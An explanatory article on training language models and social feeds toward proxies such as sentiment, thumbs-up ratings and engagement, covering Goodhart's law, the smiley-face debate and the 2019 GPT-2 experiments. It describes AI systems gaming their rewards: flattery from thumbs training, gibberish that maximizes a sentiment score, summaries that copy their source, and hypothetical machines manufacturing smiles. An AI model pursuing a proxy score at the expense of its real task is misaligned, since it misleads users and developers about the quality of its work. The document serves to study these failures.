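# Optimizing language models and recommenders toward positive sentiment or engagement

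## Rewards, proxies and the systems trained on them

Developers often train language models and social media feeds to increase a number, such as a program's estimate of how positive a text is or a measure of users' likes, replies and time spent. Computers can easily collect millions of these numbers, but no comparable measure exists for good writing, sound advice or a user's welfare, so developers use the numbers as proxies. In an early experiment in 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to continue stories in a positive tone. Companies now train chatbots partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and rank feeds by predicted clicks and replies. The results of such training are a practical test of how far people can express human values as scores.

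Suppose one system writes short stories, and its developer uses a program to score each story for cheerfulness. Another system fills a social media feed, and its operator scores each post by how likely the person scrolling is to reply to it. The developer wants good stories, and the operator presumably wants posts that people are glad to have seen. Each goal is a *target*, and the measurable signal that stands in for it, in this case the score, is a *proxy*.

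Proxy and target go together up to a point. A cheerful story is often pleasant to read, and people do reply to posts that interest them. But a story in which everyone is delighted throughout also scores very well on sentiment, and a post that makes a thousand people angry enough to reply scores very well on engagement. *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes a file in Twitter's published code that gave a reply far more weight than a like or a retweet.

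### Language models and policies

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "The letter came on Tuesday, and when Anna read it she", a decent model gives "smiled" and "cried" fairly high probabilities and "refrigerator" a tiny one. To write, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model learns the probabilities by predicting the next token across an enormous collection of documents, so its continuations resemble what people usually write, and its stories end happily about as often as the ones in that collection.

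In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the term to text by treating the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. On this view, a language model is already a policy before reward training. This earlier version is called the *base model*, and developers keep a copy as a reference point.

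### Training on a reward

A *reward* is the number that training pushes a system to increase. The training is a loop of four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a prompt and samples one or more responses.
2. A scoring procedure assigns each response a number.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model slightly, so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.
4. The loop starts again with the adjusted model.

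OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, outlines the chatbot's training in much these terms. Nothing in the loop describes a good story. Suppose the storytelling model starts out ending 20 per cent of its stories happily. If happy endings score higher, that share rises whether or not the stories get better.

The training loop requires many scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, typically sampled two million continuations per training run, far more than anyone could pay people to read. A program can compute scores for some qualities, such as cheerfulness, at this scale. When only people can judge the quality, developers first train a *reward model* to predict the reward human judges would give a response, then use it to score responses in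 their place. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings, and that comparisons worked almost as well in artificial tests. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, since political positions change. The person preferred the longer answer, but the comparison doesn't record whether that was because of the name, the caution or the length. A reward model has to infer the reasons from thousands of such choices, and may get them wrong.

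In the standard method, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. That chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent for a response that leads by one point, and about 88 per cent for one that leads by two. Adding a hundred points to every score would change no prediction, so a reward model of this kind can rank two bad answers correctly without indicating that both are bad.

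### Holding the model back, and choosing without training

Training algorithms generally keep each adjustment small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes a method that improves a model step by step while keeping it near the version that generated the responses. Over a long run, small steps can still move a model far from ordinary prose, so developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's. If the storytelling model went from 20 per cent happy endings to 100 per cent, and otherwise wrote as before, the divergence would be about 1.6 nats.

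The penalty multiplies this distance by a coefficient, β, so moving away from the base model is worthwhile only if it brings enough extra reward. A smaller β means stronger optimization toward the reward. If a happy ending earns one point and any other ending earns none, the best trade-off is to end happily about 40 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 93 per cent when β is 0.25.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in what the model writes and to keep the text close to the kind on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their story-continuation tasks, they asked people to judge only style. They relied on the penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the base model, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

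A developer can also leave the model unchanged and optimize its responses at the time of use. *Best-of-N* means drawing N responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. If a fifth of the storyteller's endings are happy and happy ones always score highest, best-of-4 returns a happy ending 59 per cent of the time and best-of-16 returns one 97 per cent of the time. This requires running the model N times for every answer.

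Best-of-N sampling is crude but works surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts visited many more websites. However, Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward model has flaws, a larger N makes it easier to find responses that exploit them.

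### Recommenders

A *recommender* selects which existing items to show a particular person, and in what order. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* applies the term to the systems behind Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

The documentation that X (2026) released with the code for its "For You" feed describes the usual procedure. The system collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network, and drops duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A model then uses the user's past actions to predict how likely the user is to respond to each post in each of fifteen ways, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, clicking on it, lingering over it, following its author, muting the author or reporting the post. The system combines these probabilities into one score, which a likely repost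 raises and a likely block lowers, and shows the user the posts with the highest scores.

The predictive model here may simply forecast accurately. The push towards engagement comes from sorting posts by those forecasts, which amounts to best-of-N sampling with a very large N and other people's posts as the samples. A recommender can only show what people have posted, so its options are more limited than a language model's. But people who post can see what does well and write more of it.

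### Sentiment, approval and engagement

The *sentiment score* comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones. The score is the classifier's estimate of the log odds that a text is a positive review, which is zero when the estimated probability is one half and rises with that probability. No reader takes part in computing the score. The human judgment in it comes from shoppers reviewing products, who presumably weren't thinking about how to rate fiction.

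*Approval* is a judgment people express on purpose, as when a paid rater picks the better of two answers, a user presses thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, or a reader taps a heart. *Engagement* is behaviour that software logs while people use a product, such as clicks, replies, viewing time, conversation length and return visits. Nobody asks these users for a judgment, and many probably don't know that pausing over a post counts. The two categories overlap, since a heart is a deliberate sign of approval but feed operators also treat it as engagement.

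Engagement is an appealing signal partly because there is so much data on it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 people from universities and seven large platforms. It concludes that signals other than engagement have much unrealized potential, and lists data quantity and quality among the obstacles to using them at scale.

### Measuring with a signal and training on it

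A company can use the same signal to measure a model's performance or to train the model. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares it with the existing one in an A/B test, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures. For the April 2025 update, which it began withdrawing within days, OpenAI also used thumbs data as an additional reward in training.

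A model's thumbs-up rate can mislead even when the model was not trained on thumbs ratings. Training on those ratings partly selects for answers that earn a thumbs-up, so a high rate afterwards shows that training worked but is much weaker evidence than before that the answers are good. Ziegler and colleagues noted the same problem in their own evaluation, where the labelling company that supplied the training judgments also supplied the final ones. They called this "perilous" because the evaluation could show that the model had fitted those judgments without showing that the judgments captured what mattered.

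The two uses are also less distinct than they seem. A company that builds ten candidate models and launches the one with the most thumbs-up ratings has run best-of-10 selection on those ratings, even though it trained none of the models on them.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about turning measures into goals comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, who was then an economist at the Bank of England, tells this history in the first person in *Goodhart's law* (2018).

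Goodhart's remark on the pattern was that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* traces the first reference to the law to "Problems of Monetary Management", one of Goodhart's contributions to a volume that grew out of a conference in Sydney in July 1975. By his own account it was a throwaway line, resting on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people know is later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), put it this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the measure itself once someone aims at it, which here is the proxy.)

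In economics, part of the explanation is that people respond to the rule. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who know the formula that will score them and alter its inputs at some cost to themselves. Users who write posts to suit a feed's ranking fit that description. With the storytelling model, the problem can arise without anyone gaming the score, because the training loop raises the probability of whatever scores well, including stories that score well by mistake.

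*Over-optimization* means that, beyond some point, raising the proxy makes the thing people care about get worse. Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's claims this. A cheerfulness score, for example, could lose all connection with quality while the stories stayed as good as they were. Over-optimization therefore needs separate evidence, and some exists for reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) reports that researchers have frequently observed the effect.

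## Choosing a signal: what sentiment, approval and engagement can say about value

Before training starts, a developer has to choose which number to reward. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a study of how feeds should weight clicks, likes and other behaviour, compares signals on three properties. *Value-faithfulness* is how well a behaviour reveals what the user genuinely prefers, meaning what they prefer on reflection, though the study acknowledges that true value is hard to define. *Strategy-robustness* is how well a signal withstands manipulation, and *noisiness* is how much it varies for irrelevant reasons. The study is about recommenders, but the same properties matter for a sentiment score or a rater's verdict.

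### Sentiment

A sentiment score has almost no noise, since a fixed classifier always gives the same text the same score. Only a change in the text can change the score, and during training the policy writes the text. The score is therefore most exposed to manipulation by the system it is supposed to guide.

Because the classifier learned from product reviews, its score depends on the kind of wording that separates happy customers from unhappy ones. A letter to a friend whose father has died might say, "I'm so sorry. He was in pain for a long time, and I know the last weeks were terrible." Many of those words would count as negative in a product review. A warning that a pan is on fire and that water will make it worse also has to convey bad news. The classifier could well score both messages below a story in which some boys spend a wonderful afternoon throwing stones at a dog and go home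 laughing.

A better classifier would fix only part of this. One that tracked who was enjoying what, and who suffered for it, might give the dog story a lower score. But the letter is sad, so measuring its sentiment more accurately would lower its score too. The letter is good because it describes something bad truthfully and kindly, which a positivity score doesn't measure.

### The dispute over smiling faces

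So a detector can fail by making mistakes or by accurately measuring the wrong thing. An older argument, with much larger stakes, depended on the same distinction.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed keeping people safe from machines far more intelligent than they are by shaping what the machines are motivated to do. He rejected fixed laws of the kind Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine could search them for loopholes. Instead, engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned permanently into more powerful machines as the source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they weren't. Hibbard also suggested rewarding the machines for predicted future happiness,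 health and wealth. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a 2006 draft book chapter. If a superintelligence ran on such a detector, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) quotes this line and calls the scenario self-contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. When the two men argued the point on public mailing lists that June, under the heading *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that anyone able to build a superintelligence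 could also build a recognizer more accurate than a person.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same thread that intelligence was irrelevant. The reward code is part of the machine and determines what it pursues, so the machine doesn't review the code and reject it if it is wrong. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so no trainer labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, their enormous number far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

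Yudkowsky set out the reasoning at length in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Two pictures are easy to tell apart by their pixels, but labelled examples don't settle which pictures count as smiles. If the positive examples are photographs of smiling people and the negative ones show frowns, cats, boats and cars, then "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label. Yudkowsky also calculates how many classifications are possible. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles.

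The essay also retells a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers' network correctly classified every photograph held back for testing, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days and all the empty forests on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

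Hibbard's best reply, later in the thread, was that people also infer categories from examples, and they mostly agree. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them, and there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley is not a human. By then he had given up the idea of permanently building in recognition. His 2004 design had two sets of learning processes. The first learned to recognize people and their happiness, and was rewarded when people agreed with it. The second learned how to act, and was rewarded when people were happy, as judged by the first.

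Hibbard was right that a capable system wouldn't confuse a drawing with a face. Current models tell them apart easily, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models absorb human values, as well as knowledge, from the text they learn from. The arithmetic in *Magical Categories* shows that examples alone can't determine a category, but not that any particular learner will settle on a bad one. The number of possible categories is just as enormous for a child learning the word "smile", and children still learn it.

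But the charge of self-contradiction doesn't work against the 2001 design, because its hard-wired recognizer stays fixed while the rest of the machine improves. The machine could come to understand fully what people meant and still be rewarded for something else. The storytelling model has a smaller version of this gap between understanding and reward. A language model may have learned a good deal about what makes a letter of condolence kind, but training it to score well on a review classifier will still push it towards cheerful text.

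Yudkowsky's more damaging point applies even if the detector picks out exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work, but a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The 2004 design replaces smiles with expressions of agreement, which a powerful machine could also manufacture.

Hibbard tried to aim past outward signs. He asked Yudkowsky to consider a system that models what makes each person happy in the long term, gives unhappiness extra weight, and counts the dead as maximally unhappy so that killing unhappy people would not count as an improvement. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That seems too harsh, since the amendments rule out some terrible outcomes, but each one fixes a fault that somebody had already thought of. Heylighen doubts such catastrophe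 scenarios but still considers badly specified criteria a real problem. He connects them to *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its reward through a loophole without achieving the intended goal.

### Approval

Hibbard's 2004 design trained the recognizer on approval, which is clearly a better signal than sentiment for ordinary text. A reader can approve of a sad letter because it is honest, give the story about the dog a low rating, and be grateful for a warning.

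Approval depends on what the judge notices at the time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole can tell at once whether the answer is clear and reassuring, but may need months to find out whether it was right. A thumbs-up in the first minute is therefore much better evidence of the answer's tone than of its accuracy.

The company influences approval by choosing the raters, writing their instructions and designing the button. Meta chose to train on the heart reaction, which invites users to show affection more than to judge accuracy. The model being trained can also influence approval, since training favours anything that makes judges feel well disposed towards it.

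Ratings are also noisy. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier findings that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions, and that displaying a predicted rating pulls people's ratings towards it. Film ratings have a further bias because people rate films they chose to watch, usually expecting to like them.

### The case for watching what people do

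Economists use the term *revealed preference* for the idea that people's choices show what they want. Joe Edelman (2021), in a draft essay since replaced, describes engagement metrics as revealed preferences added up, and notes how much markets and democracies depend on the same principle. Shops treat the customer as right, and voters' choices decide elections. Anyone who objects to ranking posts by clicks therefore needs to explain why people's choices deserve respect in a shop or a polling station but not on a phone.

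Behavioural data is also far more plentiful than answers to questions. MovieLens, a film-rating site, asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen, and Chen and colleagues report that 98.8 per cent of the 3.0 million prompts went unanswered. Answering takes almost no effort, so people can claim an interest in a forty-minute documentary because they would like to be the kind of viewer who watches it, without having to spend the forty minutes. And an operator who overrides people's choices for their own good has to substitute someone else's judgment for theirs, quite possibly that of an employee who has never met them.

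People also leave things out when they describe their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 users of personalized news with what they clicked on. The stated interests included the most-clicked category for 77 per cent of users, but matched the full set of categories they read much less well. The median overlap was 0.20, measured as the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Someone who named three categories and read three, with one in common, would score 0.20. What people click depends partly on what the recommender offers, so poor self-knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a feed built only on stated interests would have missed much of what these people read.

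The argument that behaviour is trustworthy because it takes effort to fake is weaker than it used to be, because users know that feeds respond to behaviour. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), they now consciously manipulate behaviour that researchers once considered natural, in order to influence what the feed recommends. When someone lingers on gardening posts to get more of them, the lingering is no longer a spontaneous reaction, though it isn't exactly a lie. Some signals are also harder to fake than others, since an hour of viewing takes far more time than a click.

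Asking people can also be useful, even if few reply. Chen and colleagues found 551 cases in which a MovieLens member guessed how they would rate a film they hadn't seen, then rated it at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the member's guess to all the machine predictions cut the mean squared error by 26 per cent.

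The members' advantage was smaller in ranking. For pairs of films that a member later rated differently, the members' guesses gave the right order 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the trained recommenders. The difference was not statistically significant.

This test measured whether people can predict their own later verdicts, and the trained recommenders learned mainly from ratings, so it doesn't directly compare asking people with counting their clicks. But it suggests that a person's answer can contain information missing from a huge record of past choices. Facebook Reels now ranks videos partly with a model built on survey answers, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026).

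### One user, two selves

The argument from respect for choices depends on the assumption that a person who keeps scrolling wants to keep scrolling. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this with an example. A party guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be fine. Like a well-meaning host, the platform in their model has the sole goal of making its users happy, but it can observe only their behaviour. Greed therefore causes none of the problems in the model.

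In a simplified example, each item in feed X is worth 1 to the user, who leaves after each item with probability 0.2. The average visit lasts 1/0.2 = 5 items and is worth 5. In feed Y, each item is worth 0.1 and the user leaves with probability 0.05, so the average visit lasts 20 items and is worth 2. A platform that goes by the number of items seen will choose Y, even though a visit to Y is worth less than half as much to the user. Counting the user's time makes Y look worse still. If the user could have got 0.2 from doing something else in the time each item takes, a visit to X is worth a net 4, and a visit to Y is a net loss of 2.

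The full model explains why anyone would stay in a feed like Y by giving each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. With probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*, the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each item. Every item also takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts how the visit will go on average.

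A visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives the expected length of a visit and its expected net worth to the reflective self:

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

worth = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness adds to the length and subtracts from the worth. Suppose that *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, and that the operator makes the content steadily more moreish with everything else held fixed.

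| Moreishness (*p*) | Items seen per visit | Net worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The operator can observe how many items a user consumes but not how much the user values them. Engagement can triple before the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies (how strongly items tempt the user to consume more), the setting with the highest engagement always gives the user a net value of exactly zero. They relate this result to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often the most engaged users.

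Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, which helps up to a point. If the value of each item rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the value of a visit climbs slightly, from 4 to about 4.2 at a moreishness of 0.29, then falls. Engagement keeps rising until moreishness reaches 0.85, where the visit is worth nothing, so maximizing session length is over-optimizing a proxy for value.

Engagement can mislead even when users have perfect self-control. Someone who wants to fix a tap will watch six videos if the instructions are spread across them, although one short video would have served them better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must be more moreish, hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both.

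Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, and a defender of revealed preference can still ask why. Someone who says they want to watch fewer sitcoms may be describing how they like to see themselves, and an evening of sitcoms may have been just what they needed. The assumption is easier to accept for people who regret their evenings afterwards than for people who only sound more high-minded when asked. The model is also theoretical, so it can show that a benevolent operator could go wrong in this way, but finding out how often real feeds do requires measurement.

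### When engagement tracks value

In the model, engagement is a good signal if no available content is very moreish and all of it is worth roughly the same per item. Maximizing engagement then gives the user close to the best possible visit, and people stay longer mainly because they still want more.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an upper limit on the value a user loses when a recommender chooses by engagement. If moreishness never exceeds α and the average value per item always lies within β of some figure *v*₀, the user loses at most 2β times the length of the best visit, plus α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α). With α at 0.05, β at 0.1 and *v*₀ at 3, a best visit of 10 items would be worth about 20, and the user would lose at most about 2.2 of that. The first term grows with the length of the visit because a small shortfall on each item adds up.

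Feeds X and Y are far from meeting the equal-value condition, since an item in X is worth ten times as much as one in Y. A site that hosts one kind of tutorial might meet both conditions. A general feed that mixes friends' news, celebrity gossip and science videos probably doesn't. Its operator can't check this from session lengths alone, because a longer session could come from better content or from content that is harder to stop consuming.

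The number of people who come back is a better signal than time spent, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to visit. If sessions get longer while fewer people return, the content has probably become more moreish. Return visits are still not a safe signal, because people also come across a platform's videos when friends share them elsewhere, without the reflective self deciding to visit.

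## Training a language model to write positive text

Several small early experiments used sentiment as the reward. The researchers published samples of their models' writing, and some of the failures are visible in a single line.

### The sentiment neuron

Language models tracked sentiment before anyone rewarded them for it. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model without labels to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model's running summary of the text consisted of 4,096 numbers, one of which tracked how favourable the review was. That number alone could be used to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for all 4,096.

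Researchers often call this part of the model the sentiment neuron, and it also affected what the model wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at the positive extreme, the model produced reviews such as one beginning "Best hammock ever!" At the negative extreme, it wrote about blank packages and broken products, though a few complaints opened with a compliment.

A model that already distinguishes praise from complaint should need few examples to learn which one its developer wants. Ziegler and colleagues mention this as a possible reason their experiment, two years later, needed so little human data.

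### The 2019 experiment

Ziegler and colleagues started with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 had learned from web pages, so they first trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, to get a base model that wrote fiction. In each task, the model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 more tokens, roughly a sentence or two.

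Labellers working through Scale AI saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. Under their instructions, they had to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood that the events implied. They also had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The team had first tried ratings, but one problem was that labellers' standards drifted as the model's output changed.

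A reward model then learned to predict the choices. It gives the four continuations scores *r*₀ to *r*₃, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first one is

chance = exp(*r*₀) / (exp(*r*₀) + exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃))

If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the four chances are about 53, 20, 20 and 7 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Ziegler and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that those for the base model's continuations had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

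The last stage trained the language model itself with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. A run covered about 2,000 batches of 1,024 continuations, or about two million in total. Labellers had seen at most 20,000 continuations in the 5,000 comparisons behind the main results, so the reward model had to score about a hundred times as many as people had judged.

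The reward for adding continuation *y* to excerpt *x* was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*))

π is the probability the policy assigns to the continuation, and ρ is the probability the base model assigns to it. If training has made a continuation 100 times as probable, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the continuation loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's output is the KL divergence.

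The policy that scores highest under this formula multiplies the base model's probability for each continuation by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The storytelling model's 40 and 93 per cent happy endings come from this calculation. In tests with a smaller version of GPT-2, PPO fell well short of this optimum after 2 million continuations but closed most of the gap with longer training.

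Two runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences from the base model, so Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it. They raised β by up to 2 per cent per step when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. For sentiment, the target was 10 nats. At that divergence, a continuation sampled from the policy is typically about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the base model. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token, so each word can still look fairly ordinary.

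### What the labellers preferred

Ziegler and colleagues compared the trained model with the base model on 1,024 new excerpts, and a majority of three labellers judged the trained model's continuation happier 88 per cent of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 86 per cent, but its table of results and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the work, both give 88.) Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons made little difference, as the model trained on 5,000 won 48 per cent of its contests against the one trained on 20,000.

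The team also trained a model on the Amazon review classifier instead of human choices. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77 per cent of cases. A few thousand judgments about fiction were evidently a better guide to what people find happy in fiction than a large collection of product reviews. But both results measure how well a model followed the instruction to be positive and happy, and the team did not ask the labellers which continuation made the better story.

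The labellers also often disagreed about which continuation was happiest. Two labellers choosing among the same four continuations agreed 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random picking. Two of the paper's authors agreed about 62 per cent of the time, and an author and a labeller 44 per cent. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since four continuations from one model may be about equally cheerful, but the authors' higher agreement suggests that much of the labellers' disagreement came from how they did the task. The reward model learned a rough average of the labellers' choices, which may not match any one person's idea of happiness.

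Labellers and researchers disagreed more seriously when the same team trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 98 per cent of the time for news and 71 per cent for Reddit. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 84 per cent of news articles and 96 per cent of Reddit posts, but the researchers did not. OpenAI explains that labellers wanted to work quickly, and could do so by choosing any summary that copied. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the base model. But the instructions penalized inaccuracy and never mentioned copying, so the training did not discourage it.

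### Smiles and compliments

The printed samples from the sentiment task show how the trained model got its score. In one excerpt, three people who want to help terrified villagers walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying papers. In one of the base model's continuations, they ask to speak to an officer. The constable smiles in all three of the trained model's continuations, and in one his eyes twinkle as he listens to their tales.

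In another excerpt, a character called Quinn complains that a man has no backbone and mentions a great story about Paul Gibson, the chairman of a local board. The base model begins a story about a violent election campaign and an incident at a press conference. The trained model never tells a story. It describes Gibson as intelligent and good-humoured in one continuation, as a true gentleman and "a really cute guy" in the next, and as a good man with a great smile and a great family in the third.

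Ziegler and colleagues print nine continuations from each model, for three randomly chosen excerpts. Some form of the word "smile" appears in seven of the nine from the model trained on human choices, two from the model trained on the review classifier, and none from the base model. Characters in the classifier-trained model's continuations tend to talk like satisfied customers, such as one who faces a warrior in a hall and says "I love this whole room."

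A smile or a compliment is probably the quickest way to make a scene more positive in 24 tokens, and it fits almost any scene with people in it. The sentences are mostly good English and follow the instructions, but they remove the fear or conflict that the excerpt had built up, which a novelist would usually want to keep for longer.

### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on the review classifier without the KL penalty. They print six of its continuations, two each for a passage about a woman in love, an argument about an outfit, and a conversation about someone who may have missed a flight that exploded. All six read "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark before and after it. The model's average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97 per cent probability of a positive review under the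 classifier.

The team then replaced the penalty with a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability. The output became more varied but was still nonsense. Every sample contained the phrase "Love this ride instantly", and the average score was about the same.

This is over-optimization, since the score rose almost to its limit while the text turned into gibberish. The classifier had learned from real reviews, in which words like "love" and "easily" presumably appear mostly in praise, so it hadn't learned to score strings that no customer would write. The KL penalty discourages such strings because the base model gives them almost no probability.

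Similar failures still occur in newer kinds of language model, including experimental ones that fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *IDRF* (2026) describes training such models to write one-star Amazon reviews, with a classifier supplying the reward. After training with a standard reinforcement learning method, repeats of earlier words made up 66 per cent of the words in a typical review, compared with 9 per cent in real one-star reviews. The method *IDRF* proposes reduced this to 14 per cent.

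Another remedy is to reward variety. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trains a model to finish IMDb reviews with a requested sentiment, and adds the ratio of different words to total words to the classifier's score. The share of continuations with the right sentiment rose from 60 to 99 per cent. The extra term lowers the reward for repetition, but it doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. Much of the gibberish that GPT-2 wrote under the entropy bonus had fewer repeats, so such a term would have lowered its reward less.

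### A flipped sign

The gibberish came from optimizing the correct reward too far, but in another run the reward itself was wrong. While reorganizing the code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the labellers liked least. By their account, this alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language.

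It may seem odd that reversing the penalty preserved it. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script posted online under the name Writer, offers a plausible reconstruction in which the mistake applied twice to the penalty, once on its own and once as part of the total reward. The script acknowledges that OpenAI never published the details. If *L* stands for the logarithm in the penalty, the possibilities are:

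| Code | Reward | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | *r* − β*L* | Happy and fluent |
| Total reward reversed | −*r* + β*L* | Incoherent, since moving away from ordinary prose now earns points |
| Total reward and penalty both reversed | −*r* − β*L* | Fluent, and as bad as possible by the labellers' standards |

The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished. They suggest it would have helped if labellers could have halted the training, as any worker can stop a Toyota production line by pulling a cord.

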